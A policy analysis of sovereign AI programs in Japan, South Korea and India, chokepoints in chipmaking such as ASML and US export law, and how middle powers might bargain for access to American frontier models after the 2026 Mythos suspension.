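Japan has concentrated its support for domestic models on one company, Noetra, whose main members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The government will provide up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). Later payments depend on progress. Noetra also has 44 investors, many of them manufacturers, and borrows engineers from its members and from AIST, a state research institute.

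Noetra is building models for robots, factories and other machines that deal with the physical world, rather than trying to build the world's best chatbot. In a February 2026 briefing, Japan's economy ministry (METI) and NEDO, the agency that funds the project, set the first goal as a model about as good as the open ones that Japanese companies already use. The goal acknowledges that Japan has yet to match those models. METI plans to reset the performance targets every year as the technology advances, so the project should not still be pursuing a 2026 target in 2029.

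The aim is largely defensive. Noetra's president told Asia Times that a manufacturer's production line run by a foreign AI could stop if a change in foreign law restricted the AI's use. Noetra will release the trained weights inside Japan during the project, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. A factory with its own copy could keep working even if Noetra closed.

The project is slow, however. A cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips is due to open in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). A model that handles text, images, video and sound should follow in fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space around fiscal 2030. Even if a Rubin chip were no faster than a GB300, the cluster could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Schwab and colleagues' threshold for a frontier developer,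 in about six weeks if it ran at 40% of its peak speed. Japan would therefore meet the threshold in 2028.

Until then, Noetra will rent computing power from providers in Japan. One of SoftBank's newer clusters opened in December 2025 with 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell chips and is due to grow to more than 4,000, according to *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (SB Intuitions, 2025). SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, uses the cluster to develop Sarashina, a Japanese language model. AIST has about 6,000 older Nvidia chips.

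Most of the compute that SoftBank, Japan's largest AI investor, plans to build will be under American law, which shows how little sovereignty can influence where a company invests. SoftBank was already a partner in both Stargate projects when it set up another cloud business in the United States in 2026, and it is trying to secure 10 gigawatts of power there. It says it will build gigawatt-scale data centers in Japan "as soon as preparations are in place". If Noetra's cluster used 3.1 kilowatts per chip, as Humain's latest expansion does, it would need about 85 megawatts, less than 1% of SoftBank's American target.

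Japan is also spending heavily on making chips. The government has committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. That exceeds the maximum for Noetra. Rapidus relies on technology from IBM. A working factory would make Japan less dependent on Taiwan, but AI developers would still depend on Nvidia's designs and software. Brookings supports Rapidus only "where technically and commercially realistic". That caution is probably right, because the factory has yet to prove it can produce in volume.

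### South Korea

South Korea has moved fastest. In October 2025, Nvidia announced during a visit by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the government and Korean companies would get more than 260,000 of its chips (NVIDIA, 2025). Naver Cloud is to receive 60,000, and Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government are to receive 50,000 each, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026).

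Far fewer chips have arrived. By November 2026 the government had "secured" the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, an Nvidia chip slightly slower than the GB300, and expected the rest of its share by early 2027. Secured chips may still be on order, and the number installed is closer to 10,000. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* counts 10,104 chips across 215 projects, equal to about 20,000 H100s, and reports that only 51.8% were in use in September. The vice science minister said in November that 10,000 had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Both may be right if projects had received chips but were not yet running them. Still, thousands of idle chips suggest that South Korea has problems besides a shortage of hardware.

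The purchase also depends on one foreign company, Nvidia, and for a few days it seemed to depend on Huang himself. Huang resigned on November 12, and Korean officials met Nvidia the next day to confirm that the deliveries would continue. Nam quotes Elon Musk's warning that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang rather than written contracts. The concern passed when Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later.

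South Korea's contest for a national foundation model began in 2025 with five teams and the goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Officials eliminated two teams in January 2026 and added Motif. In August they eliminated Motif, although it had the highest score on the international index. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user trials for 25. Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, so a big lead on the index added little to a team's total. The ministry thought Motif's model was less practical than its rivals, one of which is already in large-scale commercial use. Motif objected, but its elimination fits the program's aim of giving Korean companies and ministries something they will use.

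The 95% goal has not held up against the best foreign models. Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major overhaul because the gap with those models was significant, and Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) describes doubts about whether to finish the contest. Officials' view of the competition had changed because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which emerged in April. Officials decided to keep the contest, shift it toward models for particular industries and add a frontier project. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) says two finalists should emerge in February 2027.

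Each finalist can expect 1,000 chips for all of 2027. If these are B200s running continuously at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. That is slightly more than *AI 2027* estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better algorithms now get far more out of the same compute, but nobody could reach the frontier with this amount.

The frontier project is larger. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) in return for equity and that companies must match that investment. ₩3.9 trillion of the government's money is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data. Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects, because companies and ministries would switch to the frontier model if it succeeded.

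The budgets also show that keeping up is expensive. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, lists ₩1.46 trillion for 13,000 chips in 2025, or ₩112 million each. A second round in 2026 will buy 10,000 chips for about ₩2 trillion, as 최 reported in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (2026). The frontier project's chips cost ₩390 million each, more than three times the price two years earlier. Newer chips are much more powerful, and the prices may cover different amounts of supporting equipment. Even so, a government that wants the latest chips has to keep raising its budget.

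Private companies are also building AI infrastructure with foreign partners. NAVER (2026) plans to expand an Nvidia-based data center in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts with Nvidia and the Canadian investor Brookfield. NAVER describes the project as sovereign infrastructure and promises access to developers from both South Korea and the United States. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, has also paid ₩1.34 trillion for a 4.13% stake in NAVER. Korean chip designers offer a partial alternative to Nvidia. Upstage is working with one of them, FuriosaAI, but the government's plan for Korean AI chips includes connecting those chips to Nvidia's platform.

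### India

India's program is cheaper and focuses mainly on access to computing power. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Its core is a shared pool of chips owned by private cloud companies. The government pays part of the rent for start-ups, universities and public bodies, which brought the average price to about ₹65 (less than a dollar) per chip-hour.

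By early 2026 the pool had about 38,000 chips. The count covers chips that providers have agreed to offer and includes several chip models with very different speeds, so it isn't directly comparable with a single cluster like JUPITER. A shared pool suits many small users better than one developer that needs thousands of chips in the same building for months.

The government has nevertheless chosen a few companies to build Indian models. The best known, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, again roughly as many as GPT-4's training run. Sarvam presented its largest model, with 105 billion parameters, at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The model is designed for Indian languages, where a modest model may serve users well even if it is far behind in coding or mathematics. It probably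 lags the frontier by longer than Motif does, since no Indian model had matched Motif's score in the South Korean ministry's ranking six months later.

Companies pledged much larger sums around the summit. Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centers and the energy to run them. OpenAI agreed to become a customer of the Indian group Tata, starting with 100 megawatts. The pledges are more than 150 times the size of the IndiaAI Mission, but they largely resemble the Gulf agreements, because Indian companies would own the sites while many of the machines would serve American developers.

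India has plenty of AI talent, but much of it works abroad. According to Negele and colleagues, 28% of Ireland's AI workforce and 13% of Germany's took their first degrees in India. Cheap chips could persuade some of these people to stay, although India would still have to compete with the salaries and computing power available abroad.

### Whether the programs are too small

Critics of these programs can point to how small they are next to American spending. The five American companies that will spend more than $700 billion this year average about $1.9 billion a day. At that rate they would spend South Korea's frontier budget in two days, Japan's five-year budget for Noetra in a little over three, and the €30 billion for Europe's gigafactories in about 18. Brookings, which favors sovereign AI, concedes that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change the strategic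 balance.

Size matters more in a race than in most industries because the programs have to beat the leaders' future models as well as their current ones. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as GB300s would need more than three years for a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the size OpenBrain's data centers can handle in *AI 2027*. Only South Korea is due to receive a large number of chips before 2028, so the other programs would miss a takeoff in 2027.

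Supporters reply that critics are using the wrong measure, because a country that needs AI to run hospitals and defend its networks has reason to worry about losing access, whoever wins the race. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that worry concrete. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes how fears about access sped up Seoul's plans for AI to defend critical infrastructure. If a country lost access to foreign models, a weaker model that always works would be valuable.

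A fallback still has to be big enough to be useful. The South Korean government has installed the equivalent of about one H100 for every 2,600 Koreans. The United States has roughly one for every 30 Americans, although many of those serve foreign customers. If all 260,000 promised chips arrive and are at least as fast as B200s, South Korea will have the equivalent of one H100 for every 90 people. That would be a serious reserve if the government could direct private companies to share their chips in an emergency.

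The fallback argument also justifies less than its supporters usually claim. It strongly supports owning data centers and keeping copies of good open-weight models on them, but it is a weaker argument for training a national model because, as Brookings points out, near-frontier Chinese models are available at very low cost. A government might still want its own model if it feared hidden flaws in Chinese ones or expected Chinese developers to stop publishing their weights. It might also want the experience, since a country that has never trained a large model can't quickly start once new ones are no longer available to download.

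For Europe, the evidence so far favors the critics. The fallback argument is sound in principle, but most of the public money is not yet firmly committed, and Europe currently has few machines for its 450 million people. Mistral is the best part of Europe's position because its models already exist and European companies can run them on their own hardware.

Japan's program fits the reply much better. Its goal is to keep factories and robots working, its first target is to match ordinary open models, and its companies have industrial data that foreign developers lack. Its weakness is that the fallback doesn't open until June 2028, so it can't help in a crisis before then.

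In South Korea, the critics are right about the frontier project, but the supporters are right about almost everything else. The project's $7 billion, including matching funds, is about a third of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the most expensive cluster to cost in 2028. But the contest and the large stock of chips could give the country usable models and enough capacity to run them. They might even slow the leaders a little by using scarce chips that American developers want.

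India's shared pool of chips also makes more sense as a way to spread the use of AI than as an entry in the race, so the reply is stronger there too. But 38,000 chips are very few for 1.4 billion people to fall back on, and the data centers promised around the summit will help in a crisis only if India can keep them running without their American customers and suppliers.

| | European Union | Japan | South Korea | India |
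|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories, with about €1 billion of EU money firm; €2.6 billion for AI factories | Up to ¥1 trillion for Noetra; more than ¥1.7 trillion for Rapidus | ₩4.7 trillion for the frontier project; about ₩3.5 trillion for other chips | ₹10,372 crore over five years |
| Private money | €20 billion hoped for in gigafactories; €1.3 billion from ASML in Mistral | 44 investors in Noetra | Must match the ₩4.7 trillion; ₩1.34 trillion from Nvidia in Naver | About $210 billion pledged by Reliance and Adani |
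| Chips in place | About 24,000 in the largest public machine | 1,224 in one SoftBank cluster at its opening; about 6,000 at AIST | 10,104 government chips, about half in use in September 2026 | Pool of about 38,000 on offer |
| Best domestic model | Mistral's; 6–12 months behind in 2025, index score below 47 in August 2026 | No clear leader; below 47 | Motif 3, at 47; probably more than six months behind | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model; below 47, probably further behind than Motif |
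| Main foreign dependence | American chips and cloud companies | Nvidia chips, Oracle software, IBM technology | Nvidia as supplier and investor | American chips and data center customers |
| Better supported by the evidence | Too small, and the fallback is mostly unbuilt | Useful fallback, but only from 2028 | Useful fallback; too small for the frontier | Useful for access; too small as a national fallback |

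## Chokepoints in chipmaking

The American AI chips that Europe, Japan and South Korea buy depend on suppliers in those same places. Some of these suppliers are chokepoints, meaning that one or a few firms control a step in the supply chain and other firms cannot quickly replace them.

A chokepoint is stronger when it has fewer suppliers. If a chip factory can buy a machine from companies in three countries, all three governments have to block sales to keep the factory from getting one. The time needed to develop a replacement matters as much. A monopoly on something a rival could copy in six months gives its owner six months of leverage, which matters far more in a nine-month takeoff than in a ten-year rivalry.

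Chip factories also depend on suppliers after they have bought their machines. The machines need spare parts and servicing by the maker's engineers, and the factories use up chemicals every day. Suppliers that withhold any of these can therefore disrupt production even at a factory that has all the machines it wants.

CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) argues for controlling chipmaking machines as well as chips. Chips fail or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so smuggled chips help China only temporarily. This argument is good for a long rivalry but much weaker for a race that lasts months.

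### From the printing machine to the finished chip

Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which factories need to make the best chips efficiently. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, lasers inside an EUV machine hit droplets of molten tin up to 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into plasma at about 200,000 °C and gives off EUV light. Mirrors then direct the light onto the wafer.

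Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through very pure water. Factories can use them to make "7-nanometer" chips by printing each layer of the chip in several passes. TSMC introduced that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips.

ASML is the only company that makes commercial EUV machines, and it has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), co-published by the AI Futures Project. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that ASML's most advanced EUV machines cost more than $200 million each and its immersion machines nearly $90 million.

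Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce and align. ASML owns 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary, which supplies EUV parts only to ASML. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. EU law lets most such goods move freely between member states, so the German government would find it hard to stop deliveries to ASML in the Netherlands.

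Japanese companies are strong in the steps around the printing. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that records the pattern. Lasertec leads in machines that inspect the EUV masks carrying the pattern, and several other Japanese companies make the photoresist. Low and colleagues estimate Chinese producers' share at below 1% even for the photoresists used in older DUV machines. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV photoresists.

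Japan has already used its control over photoresist without American direction. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, it tightened export licensing for EUV photoresist and two other materials. Korean chip factories kept running because Japan continued to grant licences and the companies found some other suppliers, so the episode is weak evidence of what a complete ban would do.

Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a model's weights while the model runs. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that how fast data moves between memory and processor typically limits how large a model can be and how many requests it can handle. Memory of all kinds is scarce. Prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and the big cloud companies have long-term contracts for much of the supply.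 Micron could therefore hardly make up for the loss of both Korean companies.

TSMC's near-monopoly on leading AI chips would be slow to break. Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines, but moving a chip to another manufacturer means redesigning much of it, which usually takes more than a year. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, though most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

### American law in foreign factories

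The United States can block some exports by companies based elsewhere, because its law covers many goods made abroad. A foreign product needs an American licence for some destinations if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25%. Products below this "de minimis" threshold are normally exempt.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made using such technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The US government used the rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC, which had been making Huawei-designed chips in Taiwan with American machines, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

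American officials can cut off a company that disobeys the rule from American parts, software and customers, though they cannot shut down its factory in Taiwan. The rule works because companies like TSMC cannot do without those parts, software and customers.

The Dutch toolmaker ASML relies on American technology. Its light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company it bought in 2013. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool uses some American intellectual property, for example in its measuring systems or control software. A strict enough US export rule could therefore cover a machine that ASML built in the Netherlands for a Chinese customer.

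In practice, exporting an EUV machine requires the consent of both the Dutch and American governments. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence without asking the United States, but it cannot guarantee a delivery that Washington opposes. ASML itself has less freedom, since it needs a Dutch licence for the sale and American parts for the machine. If the Dutch government blocked deliveries to TSMC, Washington could retaliate by stopping Cymer's exports, which could badly hurt the Netherlands but would also reduce the supply of EUV machines.

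| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can stop it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and immersion DUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, through licences; United States, through parts and software | Machines already in factories, while parts and service last |
| Coating and inspection machines | Tokyo Electron, Lasertec | Japan; probably the United States | Machines already in factories, while parts and service last |
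| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | Japan | Factories, until their stocks run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, for its own companies; United States, for all three | AI processors that already have their memory |
| Making AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through machines and software | Chips already delivered |

The United States appears in four of the five rows and is probably the only government that could shut down most of the chain by itself. Most of its power is limited to stopping activity, such as TSMC's supply of chips to Huawei, and it cannot force Taiwanese engineers to work.

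### What Washington asked for and what it got

The American campaign began with EUV machines. From 2018, Washington pressed the Netherlands to keep them out of China. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the sale of one, and China has not received any since. Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024) attributes the ban to American rules, but the Dutch government made the decision under American pressure.

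China could still buy DUV machines and imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from servicing advanced Chinese factories. It then asked Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. Both countries broadly accepted the policy but took between nine and fifteen months to follow it. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, although ASML could ship some machines under existing licences until January 2024.

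The Dutch rules were also narrower than the American ones. In April 2026, ASML needed licences only to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). It could still sell other immersion machines to part of the Chinese market.

Servicing is the clearest case of an ally resisting US pressure. By April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the new controls. Two years later the Dutch government still allowed servicing in China. Japan and the Netherlands also won an exemption in December 2024, when the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but accepted the two countries' own controls instead.

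In 2023, both governments used national rules to control goods that are not on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports with military uses. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's argument that neither can do so. The think tank is more convincing on the practical difficulties. New controls need time-consuming legislative work in both countries, and the American export control bureau has lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier deals.

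On April 2, 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that if they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines. It would also stop any future president from lifting the existing American controls alone, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

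Supporters of the bill, such as FAI in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, argue that American companies may not sell to or service advanced Chinese factories while their Dutch and Japanese rivals often may, so Chinese chipmakers buy from those rivals instead. This shows that the present rules have a gap, but not that coercion is the best way to close it, and the allies have become more hostile since the bill appeared.

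In November the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill could stop ASML from doing any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30.

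If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce the law, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). On December 5, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that the prime minister would appeal directly to Congress. The bill's backers hope to attach it to the annual defense bill before the end of the year.

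*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a senior European official who said the White House had described the MATCH Act as Congress's own initiative. But in August a Dutch news site reported that Washington was preparing to press for a near-total ban on ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Both reports could be true if the administration wants the ban but would rather negotiate it.

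The proposed controls would cost ASML significant revenue, but it could absorb the loss. China's share of its sales has fallen from about a third in 2025 to around 20% in 2026, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut its 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML made €5 billion in profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Dutch objection is probably as much about who decides on the controls as about lost sales.

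The Netherlands also has to think about Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico. EU members enforce their own export controls, so China can punish one of them without retaliating against the whole union.

Scott Alexander's picture of client states on "very short leashes" fits Dutch decisions on EUV better than those on DUV and servicing. The Dutch government did what Washington wanted on EUV, which matters most for AI. It did only part of what Washington wanted on DUV, and did it late, and it resisted for years on servicing.

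### How far China has got

CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies do much better in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material. In lithography, they make about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

In July 2026 the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first immersion DUV lithography machines for factory tests at 28 nanometers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). China plans to build about 20 in 2027. Reporting summarized by Slashdot says that some critical parts still come from Japan and that qualifying the machines for production could take many months.

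Forecasts for Chinese DUV machines differ by several years, partly because they predict different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years. Low and colleagues expect machines good enough for 7-nanometer chips to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. Both could be right, since a Chinese company might sell many 28-nanometer machines in 2030 that were unsuitable for making AI processors, so the later date is more relevant to an AGI race.

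China is further behind in EUV. A secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from old machines and help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips by the latest reports. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Commercial production can take many years to follow a working chip. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but they weren't used in commercial production until 2019. Low and colleagues add a gap of 12 to 14 years to the date of the Chinese prototype and get 2037 to 2039. UBS also thinks Chinese EUV is unlikely within a decade, and compares China's present abilities to ASML's in about 2004. Both forecasts use ASML's history as their guide, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

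Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, compared with several hundred for ASML's commercial sources, and a machine with a weaker source prints fewer wafers an hour. Li (2026) writes in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is three to five years from mass production. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

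China could still move faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches failed, it can hire experienced engineers, and its state-backed companies don't need an early profit. AI could also speed up simulation, software and the search for faults. How much it would help is very uncertain, because the work also requires slow tests on real wafers. In an intelligence explosion, though, a replacement expected to take ten years could take less.

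ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that tighter limits would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. This is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's. The new machines would come too late to matter if the race ends before 2030, but they could arrive in time to weaken the chokepoint if a treaty like Plan A postpones superintelligence to 2040.

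### How soon a cutoff takes effect

Chips already in data centers keep running when deliveries stop, so a cutoff slows the growth of compute without reducing the existing total. If the world's total normally grows 2.25-fold a year, slightly slower than the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates, it grows 1.5-fold in six months (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If no new chips arrive during those six months, the world ends up with 1/1.5, or about 67%, of the compute it would have had. At Epoch AI's faster rate of 3.3-fold a year, the figure is 55%.

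Cutting off new chipmaking machines takes effect much later, because factories keep making chips with the machines they have. The table assumes that chip output follows its normal trend for six months, while factories install machines that have already arrived, and then stays flat. At 2.25-fold annual growth, the stock of chips after six months is 1.5 times its starting size, and factories then add 1.22 times the starting stock each year. After *t* years the stock is 1.5 + 1.22 × (*t* − 0.5), compared with 2.25<sup>*t*</sup> without the halt.

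| Time since the cutoff | Compute left if no new chips arrive | Compute left if factories get no new machines |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 100% |
| 9 months | 54% | 98% |
| 1 year | 44% | 94% |
| 2 years | 20% | 66% |
| 5 years | 2% | 12% |

*Percentages compare the stock with what it would have been without a cutoff.*

The last column probably overstates the damage. Newer designs get more computing power out of each wafer, and TSMC could switch machines from making phone chips to making AI chips. A ban on parts and service would act faster than a ban on new machines, because existing machines would start to break down. How much faster depends on how many spare parts the factories hold and how much of the repair work their own engineers can do.

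In a nine-month takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a ban on new chipmaking machines would therefore barely reduce the expected compute, while a halt in chip supplies would cut it by nearly half. Losing HBM would have much the same effect as losing the chips once manufacturers had used up their stocks. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore affect a fast takeoff, but the Netherlands could do so only by stopping ASML from servicing machines already in use. Even a total halt in chip supplies would only slow the takeoff, because developers would keep the compute they already had and could go on improving their algorithms.

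A halt at TSMC would also hurt the United States more than China. In *AI 2027*, American companies have seven times as much compute as China in August 2027. If American compute stopped growing for nine months while China's grew at the normal rate, the ratio would fall below four to one. The real change would probably be smaller, because China also relies on some foreign chips and memory.

Governments may not be able to act in time to influence a fast takeoff. Japan took nine months to match the American controls of 2022, as long as the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*. Even the 150 days in the MATCH Act are more than half that time. An allied government would need to have its rules ready beforehand.

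The most important Dutch decision for a takeoff in 2027 was probably the one made in 2019. If ASML had delivered that EUV machine and others after it, Chinese factories would have had years to learn to use them and might now be making better AI chips in much larger numbers. *AI 2027* treats China's chip shortage as part of the setting, but the shortage resulted partly from a third country's choice.

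## What middle powers could bargain for

The Dutch government served an American aim when it kept EUV machines out of China. A government that wanted to use such leverage for its own purposes would first have to decide what to ask for. For most middle powers, the obvious request is reliable access to frontier models, because twice in 2026 their companies and agencies could not get the best American ones.

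### Losing access to American models

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to organizations selected for a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand the program from about 50 organizations to about 120.

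Foreign governments therefore had to ask a private company for access while the company's own government was objecting to wider access. On May 5, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on early access to every frontier model. The think tank ORF Middle East, which reported the speech, points out that foreign regulators may think their banks need such a model but cannot make an American company provide it.

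Close allies did better at first. According to the advisory firm Dragoman, America's Five Eyes partners spent months securing access to Mythos for their agencies and banks. On June 12, Anthropic received the export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers that day and left its other models running.

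The order did not give a specific reason. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Tom Reed, interviewing Anton Leicht for 80,000 Hours, mentioned a Wired report that gave another partial explanation: Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China. If that is right, a dispute over one Korean customer contributed to every foreign customer losing access. The government lifted the controls by July 1, 19 days after imposing them. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the Commerce Department never explained them.

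European officials objected to being treated as a security risk. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued the episode showed why Europe needed to depend less on foreign suppliers.

Leicht calls the June order a "red herring" in the debate about unequal access, because Americans lost the models too. But the order applied only to foreigners, and a company able to check its users' nationality in real time could have complied without cutting off Americans. American developers now have a good reason to build such a check.

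The 19-day suspension probably did little lasting harm, since customers could use older models in the meantime. A similar suspension would matter more in an intelligence explosion, because at a progress multiplier of 3, the leading developer would complete 57 days of ordinary research in those 19 days.

### Four strategies

Chatham House describes several ways for a middle power to live with this dependence, including aligning with one superpower, specializing in something others need, and hedging by keeping working ties with both superpowers. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes putting AI adoption ahead of invention.

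| Strategy | Who follows it | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | United Arab Emirates, with the United States | The best chips and models, without the cost of developing them | The superpower can change the terms |
| Specialize | Netherlands, Taiwan | Other countries cannot easily do without the supplier | Few countries have such a company, and foreigners may buy or replace it |
| Hedge | Japan, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Indonesia | No single supplier can cut off everything | Expensive to manage, and both superpowers may become suspicious |
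| Adopt before inventing | Proposed for countries with strong industry and public services | Countries can benefit from AI without building it | Still needs access to somebody's models |

Chatham House considers alignment a reasonable choice for a country that faces serious security threats or has little technical capacity, but recommends writing down what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the arrangement. Even a written agreement can fail. Leicht's example is the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which included new data centers. The American government later brought food safety standards into the negotiations, and OpenAI backed away from its part of the plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

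Leicht would rather middle powers bargain with the companies. In his "compute-for-access" proposal, a country helps an American developer build a large data center quickly, and the developer promises in writing to offer its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later restricted exports, the developer and Nvidia would have commercial reasons to lobby for an exception. Leicht knew of no data center deal that yet included such a guarantee.

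Leicht thinks a developer would be interested in about a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years. That schedule rules out many countries, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that construction normally takes two to three years in most of the places they studied. The promise would also cover only what the developer sells commercially. Leicht expects that access to restricted models such as Mythos would require shared security standards, including checks on companies' ties to China. A government might therefore have to let American officials help decide which of its own companies may use the best AI.

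Specializing is difficult because nobody knows which companies will hold positions like ASML's in the 2030s. Governments also have to keep the companies they have. Google bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which people at the time saw as a vote of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such sales.

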